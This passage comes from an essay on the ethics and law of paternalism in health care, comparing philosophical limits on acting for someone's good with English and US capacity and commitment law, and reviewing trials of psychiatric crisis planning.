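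To defend Ruth's refusal, Nozick needs a reason to respect choices that leave the chooser worse off. His best suggestion is that people can guide their lives by an overall idea of how to live, and that doing so gives their lives meaning for them. Ruth's refusal is part of such an idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds this suggestive but not compelling. Someone could agree that a meaningful life matters and still conclude that doctors should keep Ruth alive so that she has more time to live one.

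### Small interferences and large disasters

Suppose a man has chest pains, knows he may be having a heart attack, and refuses an aspirin because he hates the taste. His wife could crush one into his tea. An absolute constraint forbids her from doing so, even if the aspirin would save his life.

In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson argues that people have no absolute right against paternalism, because the harm of interfering has to be weighed against the benefit to the person, which can be enormous. A right against paternalism protects people's interest in running their own lives, but some interferences damage that interest far more than others. A seat-belt law barely affects it, whereas a religious government that dictated every important choice would destroy it. Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right whatever the stakes.

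Arneson was criticising Joel Feinberg, another American philosopher, who held that a person's authority over their own life does not shrink when the interference is small. Malm (2005) quotes him as saying that "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) similarly accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely".

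Nozick was unsure whether the constraint against harming one person to spare others is absolute. In *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from his book, he asks whether someone could inflict slight discomfort on one person to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. He concedes that the constraint may not feel absolute when the suffering is human, and he leaves open whether constraints would hold in the face of "catastrophic moral horror".

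One compromise is a constraint that gives way once enough is at stake. This would let the wife use the aspirin. But when only one person and one refusal are involved, such a threshold works just like a large weight against interfering. Ruth's protection would then depend on the doctors correctly judging how serious the interference is. A transfusion is a minor procedure physically, but some Witnesses have compared a forced one to rape. Defenders of the constraint could avoid this problem by saying that only disasters for many other people can override it, but then the wife may not use the aspirin.

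Walter's case is harder for Nozick, who connected constraints to abilities such as reasoning and guiding one's life by an overall plan. Walter has lost most of these abilities. Nozick suggested that beings with only some of the features of persons would have an intermediate status, though he had animals in mind. He also considered a view he labelled "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which lets people harm animals whenever the total benefit outweighs the loss, but protects human beings with strict constraints. He thought this view inadequate even for animals. It would be alarming if dementia put Walter under the rule for animals, because staff could then do anything to him that did more good than harm. But if a constraint still protects him fully, nobody may wash him while he objects, even when his skin breaks down.

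Nozick's argument about separate lives does help in one common situation. If staff shower Walter at nine because it suits the rota, they are making him suffer for other people's convenience, and his need to be clean doesn't justify that.

### Feinberg and the man at the bridge

Feinberg thought that before interfering for someone's good, we should ask whether the choice is really theirs, not whether it is wise. He started from Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill said an officer may seize the man without any real infringement of his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river.

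In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg built the general rule of soft paternalism on this example. He considers a choice fully voluntary if the person knows the relevant facts and is free from coercion, compulsion and clouded judgement. Most choices fall somewhat short of this.

How foolish a choice looks is only evidence of whether it is voluntary. If a policeman sees a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe, he may use force to stop him, because hardly anyone would do this voluntarily. A tribunal should then examine the evidence, and if it finds that the man is calm, competent and acting freely, it has to let him go ahead.

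Feinberg also imagined a patient who asks for a drug that the doctor says will harm him. What the doctor may do depends on the patient's answer:

- If he says the drug is harmless, he has a medical fact wrong, and refusing him protects him from his own ignorance.
- If he says that he wants to be harmed, the wish is so odd that the doctor may presume something is wrong with him, though evidence could overturn this.
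- If he says that the pleasure is worth the risk, he is making a judgement of value, and the state has no business declaring it unsound.

Ruth most resembles the patient who accepts the risk. She isn't trying to die, but she would rather die than disobey God. Her doctors know more than she does about blood loss but have no expertise in what God forbids. If she thought prayer would replace the lost blood, she would be more like the patient who has his facts wrong.

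The bridge example is misleading in one respect, because the man can still cross five minutes later, but a transfusion can't be undone. Doctors have to find out whether Ruth means her refusal before they give her blood, and many Witnesses carry a signed card for this reason. If Ruth had arrived unconscious and without a card, Feinberg's rule would let the doctors presume that she wanted to live.

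Walter's resistance is probably not voluntary in Feinberg's sense, because he doesn't understand what he is refusing, but that alone doesn't justify washing him by force. Feinberg points out that a drunk man should be allowed to walk home along a safe road, since even nonvoluntary choices deserve protection unless they are dangerous. Missing one shower is rarely dangerous. After several more days in wet clothes, with broken skin, Walter's situation would be closer to that of the man at the bridge, and the case for intervening would be stronger.

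### How "not really voluntary" can stretch

In a later book, *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg required only that a choice be voluntary enough, and he raised the standard as the possible harm became more serious and harder to reverse. This is sensible up to a point, since a careless decision about surgery matters more than one about lunch, but it also gives helpers considerable discretion to decide that a choice isn't voluntary enough to respect.

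Suppose voluntariness is scored from 0 to 10 and Ruth, who is tired and in some pain, scores 7. If refusing a sleeping pill requires a 3 and refusing a blood transfusion requires a 9, she is allowed to refuse the pill but not the transfusion, although her state of mind is the same. Her 7 would probably be enough to accept the transfusion, because accepting it is much less risky. Hardly anyone in a hospital bed is free from fear and pain, so a doctor who dislikes a patient's answer can usually find a standard it doesn't meet.

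Feinberg claimed that society never needs hard paternalism, because soft paternalism can justify every reasonable restriction. In *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, Pope (2005) replies that soft paternalism seems sufficient only because Feinberg stretches it to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. Pope would rather people admitted to relying on hard paternalism, so that others could criticise it.

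A law that makes walkers wear bright red in the hunting season can test whether someone is a hard or a soft paternalist. Feinberg could defend it as protection for people who forget that hunters might shoot them. Arneson therefore imagines a case in which everybody knows the danger, the walkers have insurance, and the hunters would feel no guilt. He still finds the law obviously sensible because it stops reckless people from getting shot, which is a hard paternalist's reason. Someone who supported the law originally but not in this case is a soft paternalist.

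The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, by the philosopher C. L. Ten, distinguishes a flaw in how someone makes a decision from a bad result of that decision. Soft paternalism justifies interference only when both are present. Ten also explains why people confuse the two. We admire mountaineers, so we assume the climb is worth the risk to them. We can't see what anyone gains from driving without a seat belt, so we conclude that the driver hasn't thought it through, though he may simply hate seat belts more than we do.

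Ten's distinction suggests a safeguard: requiring the helper to describe the defect in a person's decision without mentioning the result. "She thinks she has lost half a litre of blood, but it is two litres" meets this requirement, while "Nobody in her right mind would choose to die" does not, because it relies on the result. W. G. South's letter about removing Aboriginal children would probably have failed this test.

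Another safeguard is to count any choice as autonomous, without examining the reasoning behind it, if the patient is competent, has the relevant information and isn't being coerced or manipulated. Doctors must then respect the choice. Walker (2014), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, calls this a "black box" view. It protects Ruth well, but Walker has reservations about it. One difficulty is that it gives doctors no special reason to hesitate when a patient's choice contradicts what he has said he values.

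### Choosing against one's own values

The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande described Joseph Lazaroff, a widower in his early sixties with incurable cancer that was paralysing his legs. Spinal surgery might have restored some of his strength, but he was unlikely to survive it and get home. He chose to have it and died in intensive care about two weeks later. Gawande thought Lazaroff had chosen badly, because the choice went against Lazaroff's own values, and suggested that doctors may sometimes intervene in such choices.

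When a patient chooses against their own values, intervening seems less objectionable because the doctor appears to be taking the patient's side against a lapse. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disagrees. In a 2008 chapter, *Caring, Minimal Autonomy, and the Limits of Liberalism*, she argues that a person can choose against their values and still be exercising autonomy if the choice comes from something they care about.

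Jaworska means more by "caring" than wanting. Hirsch (2023), in *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents*, illustrates her idea with Paul, a three-year-old who has a hamster. Paul is delighted when it comes out and worries that it is ill when it hides. Before a holiday, he makes his grandmother swear to look in the cage every day. He also sometimes wants sweets in the morning, but he forgets about them within the hour. He has never reflected on whether hamsters matter, but his feelings and plans about this one fit together over time. Jaworska thinks this makes caring more fully a person's own than a passing desire is.

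Lazaroff still talked about the day he would go back to work. If he cared about that deeply enough, his decision may have been his own even though it conflicted with other things he had said. Jaworska doesn't claim that every such choice comes from caring, but she wants doctors to be especially cautious before ruling it out, because a choice that comes from caring may deserve the highest level of protection. Caring can be hard to tell from panic, particularly when a patient has only an afternoon to decide.

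Suppose Ruth left her religion years ago and thinks its teaching on blood is mistaken. She still refuses a transfusion because her mother died refusing one, and she can't bring herself to accept it. Her doctors could rightly call this inconsistent, but on Jaworska's account her refusal may still deserve as much respect as a believer's.

Walter's momentary fear of cold water isn't caring, but he may still care about his privacy if he gets upset whenever strangers undress him and not when his wife does. Hirsch argues that people in the middle stages of dementia can care in this way, and that others then have a duty to help them act on it. Her example is Martha, who can't name the day of the week but regularly takes part in Alzheimer's research, is pleased afterwards, and gets angry when staff keep her out. Walter's dementia is more advanced than Martha's, and Hirsch doesn't expect to find this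 kind of concern in the late stages. His carers would have to watch him for some time to find out whether he has it.

### What it is like to receive care

The ethics of care, which developed from the psychologist Carol Gilligan's work in the early 1980s, starts from the fact that everyone depends on other people for part of their life. The limits it sets on acting for someone's good concern how people treat each other when one depends on the other.

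Joan Tronto, an American political theorist, listed four qualities of good care in *Moral Boundaries* (1993): attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. To be responsive, a carer has to find out how the person experiences the care. Tronto warned that imagining oneself in the other person's place isn't enough, because that person may be quite different. A carer who loves hot showers will learn little about how Walter experiences a shower by imagining taking one. The patient deciders in Cologne made much the same mistake when they restricted strangers' choices according to their own ideals.

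Walter is shouting in response to the care, so a responsive carer would try something else. Philip Sloane and colleagues tested this approach in a 2004 trial with 73 nursing home residents whose dementia made bathing difficult. Staff learned to adapt the shower to each resident, or to wash residents in bed with warm, damp towels while keeping them covered. Aggressive incidents fell by 53% with the adapted shower and by 60% with the towels, but did not fall significantly under usual care. Much of the resistance must therefore have been to the method. Some aggression remained, so responsiveness can reduce how often a carer has to choose between force and neglect, but it doesn't remove the choice.

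In *Learning from My Daughter* (2019), the American philosopher Eva Kittay argues that care is complete only when the other person takes it up as care. A carer can do everything right and still not have cared for someone, just as a teacher can explain something well to a pupil who learns nothing. Taking up care doesn't require words. Kittay's daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities, doesn't speak, but she can relax, smile or pull away.

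If Kittay is right, giving Ruth blood by force isn't care, whatever the doctors feel for her. They might accept this and say they have at least saved her life. To rule out the transfusion, Kittay's account needs the further claim that only care would justify it. Timing is also a problem, because if gratitude a decade later could complete the care, doctors could always hope for it. Ten uses the term "manufactured consent" for approval that the interference itself has produced. An extreme example is the inventor in Williamson's story, who says he is happy after the robots have operated on his brain.

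Miller (2005) argues in *A Kantian Ethic of Care?* that the duty to help includes this limit. People must respond to one another's "constitutive needs", meaning what a person requires to develop, keep or regain the ability to act. In doing so, they must preserve the person's dignity and advance the ends that the person has chosen. Ruth's need for blood is plainly constitutive, since she can't act if she dies. But her doctors must also advance her ends, and accepting blood isn't one of them. They could still give her drugs that reduce bleeding, or recover and return her own blood if she accepts that, as some Witnesses do.

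### Morris's criticism of care

Jenny Morris, a disabled British writer and disability-rights campaigner, doubted that improving care would solve the problem. In *Care or Empowerment?* (1997), she argued that caring for disabled people had come to mean taking responsibility for them, which implied that they could not take responsibility for themselves. Professionals and relatives then made decisions in the name of care, and the disabled person's lack of power looked like a natural result of the disability. So she didn't think services could offer both care and empowerment.

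Morris and others in the independent living movement wanted disabled people to control the help they received. On this view, a woman who can't wash herself is independent if she decides who washes her, when and how. She may need money to hire a personal assistant. Her power to dismiss the assistant reverses the relationship Hinton described when he said that you can't fire your mother.

Care ethicists have accepted much of this. Tronto replies that everyone receives care, including the executive whose cleaner empties the bins, so needing it doesn't show that someone is incapable. Kittay points out that some people, like her daughter, can't direct an assistant. If independence means directing one's own help, it still excludes them, and they may look like failures by a standard meant to free disabled people. Morris moved some way towards the care ethicists in 2001, when she called for an ethics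 of care that promotes human rights.

In *Revisioning Care Ethics as a Critical Framework*, Kenofer (2022) argues that there is no point in simply asking for more care, because care is already everywhere and some of it is oppressive. Kenofer cites the philosopher Uma Narayan, who warned against developing care ethics in a way that encourages paternalism. Narayan had in mind colonial rule, which its defenders often described as care for the colonised. Kenofer defines paternalism as exerting control over someone through one's relationship with them. Under this definition, a carer who makes Walter wait for his lunch until he has washed is acting paternalistically, even without using physical force.

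Morris's criticism supports Ruth, who can give instructions. It is less help to Walter's carers, because he can't manage a budget or explain to an assistant what he wants. His family could still ask who decided on showers at nine, and whether they benefit Walter or the staff.

### Building up the ability to choose

Philosophers who write about "relational autonomy" think that people become and remain able to run their own lives partly through other people. *Relational Autonomy*, a collection that Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited in 2000, made the idea widely known. The modest version is a causal claim that people learn how to make choices from parents, friends and teachers, and can lose confidence in their own judgement if others constantly dismiss it. The stronger version is that certain relationships are part of what autonomy is, so a person under another person's control lacks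 it however clearly they think.

Helpers can still do a lot under the modest claim. A doctor can talk to Ruth alone, explain the alternatives, and ask what she would want if nobody else ever found out. The last question matters because Witnesses may shun a member who willingly accepts blood. If Ruth wants the transfusion but fears losing her family, she may consent if the doctor promises confidentiality. A carer can hand Walter the flannel and let him wash his own face. This fits Avorn and Langer's finding that residents whom staff only encouraged did better than those they physically helped.

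The stronger claim is riskier, because a doctor who thinks that no member of a strict religious community can be autonomous has an excuse to ignore all of their refusals. This is another way of stretching "not really voluntary", by treating the patient's relationships as the defect. The philosopher John Christman argued in 2004 that theories that make the stronger claim could support paternalism towards people who freely accept a traditional way of life.

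Even if Ruth's congregation has pressured her, giving her blood by force would replace the elders' judgement with the doctors', and the decision still would not be hers. Relational autonomy therefore justifies a good deal of support, but not force. Its weakness is that support takes time. Doctors can have a long private conversation with Ruth a month before her operation, but not when she is losing consciousness.

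### What each limit permits

| Limit | Giving Ruth blood | Washing Walter while he resists |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute side constraint | No | No, if the constraint still covers him |
| Side constraint with a threshold | Only if saving her life is enough to lift it | Yes, once the danger to his health is great enough |
| Feinberg's soft paternalism | No, if her choice is voluntary enough | Yes, if waiting is dangerous |
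| Jaworska on caring | No, even if she contradicts her own values | Not in ways that ignore what he still cares about |
| Tronto's responsiveness | Very hard to defend | Only after carers have tried other methods |
| Kittay's completed care | It would not count as care | It would not count as care unless he came to accept it |
| Morris on control | No | Unclear, because he can't direct his helpers |
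| Relational autonomy | No, but doctors should help her decide freely | It supports helping him take part, but not force |

Almost all of these limits protect Ruth. Even Conly, who defends coercive laws, wants them to serve people's own ends, and Ruth's refusal serves hers. But the limits protect her for different reasons, so people who agree about her case can disagree if it changes slightly.

Suppose Ruth doesn't share her congregation's beliefs and refuses a blood transfusion only because her husband has said he will leave her if she accepts it. He won't go out of the room, and she has ten minutes to decide. Nozick would respect her refusal, since a husband who threatens to leave violates nobody's rights. Feinberg could allow doctors to treat her if the pressure made her refusal insufficiently voluntary. A defender of relational autonomy would agree with Feinberg about the pressure and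 would want to send the husband out, but if he refused to go, would have no argument for the transfusion beyond Feinberg's.

In Walter's case, the disagreement is mostly about what the carer has to do before using force. Feinberg's rule concerns whether Walter's choice is voluntary and how dangerous it is, so it hardly addresses whether the water is warm, which Tronto would want to know first. These views can be combined. A carer could reasonably try the towels today, wait until tomorrow, and hold Walter's hands gently only if his skin is breaking down. The absolute constraint is incompatible with this approach because it forbids holding his hands, however gently.

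Philosophers still disagree about whether to follow Walter's earlier wishes or his present ones. Suppose he shaved and put on a clean shirt every day of his working life, and once told his wife that he would rather be held down than left dirty. Under Feinberg's idea of sovereignty, people can bind their future selves, so this would count heavily in favour of washing him. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that carers should honour the values people held while they were competent, even when these conflict with what they want later. Jaworska replied that some people with dementia still have values, and that these count now. If Walter still cares about keeping strangers' hands off him, washing him by force would respect his earlier values at the expense of his present ones.

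## Legal limits on compulsory care and how well they work

A surgeon whose patient refuses an operation can't wait for philosophers to agree. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 provides a procedure for patients aged 16 or over. It is close to soft paternalism, because other people may make a decision for someone only if that person lacks the capacity to make it. The Act has five principles:

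- Assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise.
- Take all practicable steps to help a person decide before concluding that they can't.
- Don't treat a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise.
- When deciding for a person who lacks capacity, act in that person's best interests.
- Before doing so, consider whether something less restrictive would achieve the same purpose.

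### One refusal, step by step

Suppose the old man falls again and breaks his hip. The surgeon wants to operate the next day, because without surgery the man will probably never walk again and may die of complications. The man refuses because his brother went into hospital with a broken hip and never came home.

The surgeon has to start by assuming that the patient can decide. The patient's age and forgotten tablets don't show that he can't, because capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who can't handle complex finances but can choose what to buy at the local shop.

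If he seems muddled, staff have to help him before they judge his mental capacity. The government's explanatory notes to the Mental Capacity Act 2005 suggest making the person comfortable or bringing in an expert to help him express his views. For the old man, it might be enough to find his hearing aid, wait for a strong painkiller to wear off, and ask what happened to his brother.

Legal Action Group's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005* discusses the four parts of the test for mental capacity. A person must be able to understand the information relevant to a decision, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate the decision. If an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain prevents them from doing any one of these, they lack capacity for that decision. Anyone who claims that a person lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not.

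If the patient passes the capacity test, he may refuse the operation even if the refusal kills him. The surgeon may not override him, however large the expected benefit, so the law works as a side constraint. The rule about unwise decisions also prevents the surgeon from using the refusal itself as proof that the patient can't think clearly.

The word "weigh" leaves the most room for paternalism, because a doctor who finds a choice absurd may conclude that the patient can't have weighed it properly. In a 1993 case that helped to shape the test, a judge resisted this reasoning. C was a patient with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, and believed that he had once been a great doctor. He had gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon put his chance of surviving without an amputation at about 15%, but C refused the operation. The judge found that he understood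 and could weigh what the surgeon had told him, and barred the hospital from amputating without his consent. C survived after more limited treatment.

If the old man fails the test, somebody else has to decide what is in his best interests. The decision-maker must consider his past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and must normally consult people such as his daughter. She can't decide for him unless he has given her power of attorney over his health. East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that if he had no family or friends to consult, an independent advocate would have to take part in a decision about serious treatment or a long stay in a care home.

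A refusal can therefore matter a great deal even when the person lacks capacity. In 2015 a judge considered the case of Mr B, a mentally ill man of 73 who would soon die unless surgeons amputated his infected foot. Mr B lacked capacity and fiercely opposed the operation. The judge visited him in hospital and ruled that amputating against his will would not be in his best interests. C was entitled to refuse surgery himself, but Mr B needed a judge's agreement.

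The principle about less restrictive options would matter most if the old man later lost the capacity to decide where to live. The people deciding for him would then have to consider a night carer or an alarm before a nursing home.

Professionals don't always follow these rules. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2014 blamed paternalism in health care and risk aversion in social care. It also heard that some staff used the presumption of capacity as an excuse to leave vulnerable people without help. Hirsch lists scholars' criticisms of the Act itself, including that it treats capacity too narrowly as a matter of reasoning, ignores relational autonomy and leaves the best interests standard unclear.

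### When capacity is not enough

Suppose a woman has diabetes and bipolar disorder, and understands both illnesses and their treatments. She can legally refuse insulin even if she will die without it. But if she meets the criteria for detention under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can give her medicine for her bipolar disorder against her will. Those criteria concern her disorder and the risk to her or to others, and having the capacity to decide about her treatment doesn't exempt her. However, doctors can't give electroconvulsive therapy to a patient who has capacity and refuses it, except in some emergencies.

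Under section 2 of the 1983 Act, a hospital can hold someone for 28 days for assessment. Section 3 allows six months for treatment, which the hospital can renew. *Feasibility testing and preliminary trial of a crisis planning and monitoring intervention* (Johnson, Birken and colleagues, 2025) recruited 80 patients who were in hospital after detention under one of these sections. All 80 had the capacity to consent to joining the trial. This shows that people can be detained and still have the capacity to make some decisions, though it doesn't show that these patients had the capacity to refuse medicine, which is a different decision.

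The psychiatrist George Szmukler and the lawyer John Dawson argue that separate rules for mental illness are discriminatory. They proposed a single law for all patients, under which doctors could override a patient's decision only if the patient lacked capacity. Northern Ireland passed a law of this kind in 2016 but has brought only parts of it into force. One difficulty is what to do about someone who has capacity but threatens other people. Szmukler would apply the same rules to them as to a dangerous person without a mental illness, whom the state usually can't detain until they have committed an offence.

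England has kept separate laws. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) traces the latest reform to an independent review that Sir Simon Wessely led in 2018. The resulting Mental Health Act 2025 became law that December. When its main provisions come into force:

- doctors will have to show a risk of serious harm before detaining someone;
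- treatment will need a reasonable prospect of helping the patient or preventing deterioration, according to Local Government Lawyer's *The Mental Health Act 2025*;
- the first period of detention for treatment will fall from six months to three;
- people will get help to record their wishes for a future crisis in an "advance choice document".

Clinicians will have to "have regard" to these documents, which NHS Providers takes to mean that they must give a reason for not following one. This duty is much weaker than a right to refuse. Hospitals will also no longer be able to detain someone for long-term treatment solely because of autism or a learning disability. The British Institute of Human Rights' *Five human rights changes in the Mental Health Act 2025* reports warnings that such people may instead be confined under the Mental Capacity Act or given a psychiatric diagnosis that doesn't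 fit.

Only a few provisions of the Mental Health Act 2025, mostly about offenders, took effect in February 2026, according to *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*. Camden Council tells its staff in *Mental Health Act 2025* to keep working under the 1983 Act and expect no substantial changes before 2027.

### Danger and commitment in the United States

Kenneth Donaldson entered a Florida state hospital in 1957 after his father asked a court to commit him. The hospital kept him for nearly 15 years and gave him little treatment. He repeatedly asked to leave, and a friend and a halfway house offered to take him in. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state can't constitutionally merely confine a person who is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing family or friends. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that mental illness alone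 does not disqualify someone from "preferring his home to the comforts of an institution".

The Court left open whether a state may confine a harmless person in order to treat them. The words "without more" in its ruling matter because Donaldson had received little except custody. *Involuntary Civil Commitments* (2015), from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, therefore overstates the ruling when it describes it as a ban on holding anyone who isn't dangerous. States have used the latitude the Court left them. The Institute found that by 2015 all 50 allowed commitment for danger to oneself or others, and 46 allowed it for "grave disability", which usually means being unable to meet basic needs such as food and shelter. It also counted 23 states with some form of "need for treatment" standard, though several used this only for treatment outside hospital.

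Several governments have recently tried to widen commitment further. New York, one of the four states without a grave disability rule in 2015, added inability to meet basic needs to its criteria in 2025. That July, President Trump signed an order aimed at moving homeless people off the streets. CBS News' *Trump policy clears way for civil commitment of homeless in some states* (2026) reports that federal agencies have since given states permission to commit more homeless people with mental illness or addiction. In *New Kentucky law expands mental health treatment options* (Buczek, 2026), supporters of the law say it will give courts more tools to help people with mental illness.

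Widening a commitment law doesn't necessarily lead to more compulsion. In 2023 California extended its definition of grave disability to cover severe addiction and people who can't keep themselves safe or get necessary medical care. *This law was supposed to force more Californians into mental health treatment* (Kendall and Wiener, 2026) found that three years later the change had led to long-term care for few people. North Carolina's leaders, by contrast, want fewer unnecessary commitments, more voluntary treatment and better care afterwards, according to *‘The story is always the same’* (Knopf, 2026). The Pittsburgh finding that admission harmed patients whose cases were judgement calls gives states a reason to be cautious about widening their criteria.

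### Will and preferences

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in force since 2008, goes further than either country's law. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, which means they have rights and can exercise them, for example by signing a contract or refusing an operation. States must give them the support they need to use this capacity, and safeguards must respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". Under English law, the power to decide depends on mental capacity.

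The UN committee that monitors the Convention interpreted Article 12 in its General Comment No. 1 (2014), in roughly these steps:

1. Poor decision-making ability, real or supposed, is no reason to take away a person's legal capacity.
2. Tests of mental capacity discriminate, because assessors apply them mainly to disabled people, and they assume that someone can accurately judge the workings of another person's mind.
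3. States must therefore replace systems in which others decide for a person with systems that support the person's own decisions.
4. If nobody can establish what a person wants despite serious efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, not on his or her best interests.

Under this standard, the judge in Mr B's case would only have had to work out what Mr B wanted, which he had made very clear. The result would have been the same, but it would not have depended on how the judge weighed a few more years of life against the distress of a forced amputation.

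Many psychiatrists think this fails people in acute crisis. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the General Comment threatens other rights of people with mental illness, including health, liberty and life. A man in a manic episode might give away his savings, go a week without sleep and refuse all treatment. If others respect what he says then, he may lose his home and his marriage before he recovers. Some lawyers also think the committee misread the treaty. The Essex Autonomy Project, a group of lawyers and philosophers, concluded in 2014 that the Mental Capacity Act doesn't fully comply with the Convention, but that the Convention doesn't require states to abolish best interests decisions.

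Defenders of the General Comment reply that it doesn't call for abandoning a person in crisis. They say the people supporting him should keep talking to him, offer him somewhere quiet to stay and use whatever he has said about earlier episodes. The legal scholars Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake have proposed that a state could still intervene to prevent grave harm if its rules made no reference to disability. A police officer could then pull anyone back from a ledge, but such a rule is less suited to a mania that lasts for weeks than to a danger that passes in minutes.

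Szmukler suggests distinguishing a person's will, meaning their deep and lasting commitments, from a preference of the moment. The manic man's will might be to stay married and keep his house. Treating him would then respect his will while overriding his preference. But as Berlin warned, a helper can always claim to know what someone really wants.

The man can reduce this danger by stating his wishes in advance. In a "self-binding directive", a person consents while well to compulsory admission and treatment under stated conditions. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* compares this to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. These directives suit illnesses like bipolar disorder, in which capacity comes and goes and people can learn from earlier crises, but they can't help someone in a first episode.

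The UK has ratified the Convention. The United States has signed it but not ratified it. General Comments are influential but don't bind governments. No country has completely given up compulsory psychiatric treatment, so the disagreement about what would happen if one did is largely hypothetical.

### Trials of planning ahead

Several of these limits rest on principle alone. Researchers haven't randomly assigned patients to have an informed refusal respected or overridden, and the old man's right to refuse surgery wouldn't depend on the result. They haven't tested the rule in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* or the UN committee's rejection of best interests this way either. But they have tested whether planning ahead makes compulsion less common.

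An advance statement records what treatment a person would want in a future crisis. A joint crisis plan is an advance statement that the patient negotiates with the clinical team. In the earliest trial, published in 2002, Alexia Papageorgiou and colleagues gave English patients a booklet to fill in. Claire Henderson and colleagues tested joint crisis plans in 2004. *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) repeated that test with 64 English mental health teams.

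In Rotterdam, *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014) compared crisis plans made with a clinician, plans made with a patient advocate, and no plan. In Zürich, Barbara Lay and colleagues added monthly phone calls for two years, an approach that Johnson and colleagues adapted for England. In France, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) tested advance directives prepared with help from peer workers, who have been psychiatric patients themselves.

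| Trial | People | Compulsory admission with planning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papageorgiou and colleagues | 156 | 19% | 21% |
| Henderson and colleagues | 160 | 13% | 27% |
| Thornicroft and colleagues | 569 | 18% | 20% |
| Ruchlewska and colleagues (court orders only) | 212 | 13% | 26% |
| Lay and colleagues | 238 | 28% | 43% |
| Tinland and colleagues | 394 | 27% | 40% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 80 | 26% | 32% |

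Compulsory admission was less common with planning in every trial, but the differences in the first, third and last rows could easily be due to chance. A meta-analysis of the first five trials, cited by Tinland and colleagues, found that planning reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25% (95% confidence interval 7% to 39%). If 40 in 100 patients would otherwise face compulsory admission, that means 10 fewer. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* mentions another meta-analysis that found a 23% reduction, but the two analyses share some trials, so they aren't independent.

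The Zürich result is the least reliable of the positive results, because a third of the planning group dropped out, compared with a seventh of the others. Without it, the pooled reduction is 22% and falls just short of statistical significance. In the Dutch study, planning reduced court-ordered admissions, which judges approve after a medical report, but had no significant effect on emergency admissions, where a plan might seem most useful.

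The trial by Thornicroft and colleagues is the largest and found almost no effect. Staff at some sites hadn't fully carried out the planning, and many did it in routine review meetings that took little account of what patients wanted. Johnson and colleagues add that staff seldom looked at the plans afterwards. These problems explain the result reasonably well, but the result still matters because a health service that adopted the plans nationally would probably have the same problems. The participants may also not have been typical. National Elf Service's *Joint crisis plans to prevent compulsory admissions* reports that the researchers assessed more than 5,700 people to enrol 569.

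### What the plans may have changed

The French figures suggest that planning changed how people entered hospital more than whether they did. About 36% of the planning group and 40% of the comparison group went into hospital at least once, a difference that could be due to chance. All 79 people hospitalised in the comparison group had at least one compulsory admission, while 17 of the 70 hospitalised in the planning group went in only voluntarily. If those 17 would otherwise have been admitted by force, they benefited from planning even though they still went to hospital.

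It is less clear that the documents themselves prevented compulsory admissions. Only 107 of the 196 people in the planning group completed one, and only 29 used it in a crisis. The trial's results imply that planning spared about 25 people a compulsory admission. For the documents alone to explain this, they would have had to prevent an admission for nearly all of the 29 people who used them. Contact with a peer worker may have helped in other ways, perhaps by making people readier to seek help early. Participants and staff also knew who was in which group, which could have influenced decisions about admission.

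The latest English trial was too small to show whether crisis planning reduces repeat detention. National Elf Service's *Can crisis planning reduce repeat sectioning?* gives the results after a year for the 69 people the researchers could follow up. Of the 35 offered planning, 26 avoided another detention, compared with 23 of the 34 receiving usual care. Planning could plausibly have halved the odds of avoiding detention or nearly quadrupled them. The trial mainly tested whether a larger one was feasible, and 25 of the 38 people offered planning received at least the minimum amount.

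None of the plans in the first five trials was legally enforceable, so the trials tested help with planning rather than a right to have the plan followed. Roa Contreras, Miner and colleagues (2025), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, found that legal force varies widely between American states and between countries, so a psychiatrist may not have to try the medicine a patient has named. Staff may not even see the document. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* argues that training and support for patients won't solve this, and proposes digital versions that staff can open in a crisis.

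### Supporting decisions

Supported decision-making has a wider aim than crisis planning. A supporter helps the patient understand the options and express a choice, but the patient decides. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) reviewed 140 articles on supported decision-making and shared decision-making, in which the patient and clinician decide together. Of 13 studies that measured general psychiatric symptoms, eight found significant improvements, though some of these only compared patients before and afterwards. Six of the seven controlled studies of quality of life found no significant benefit. Many of the studies were small or had trouble delivering the support.

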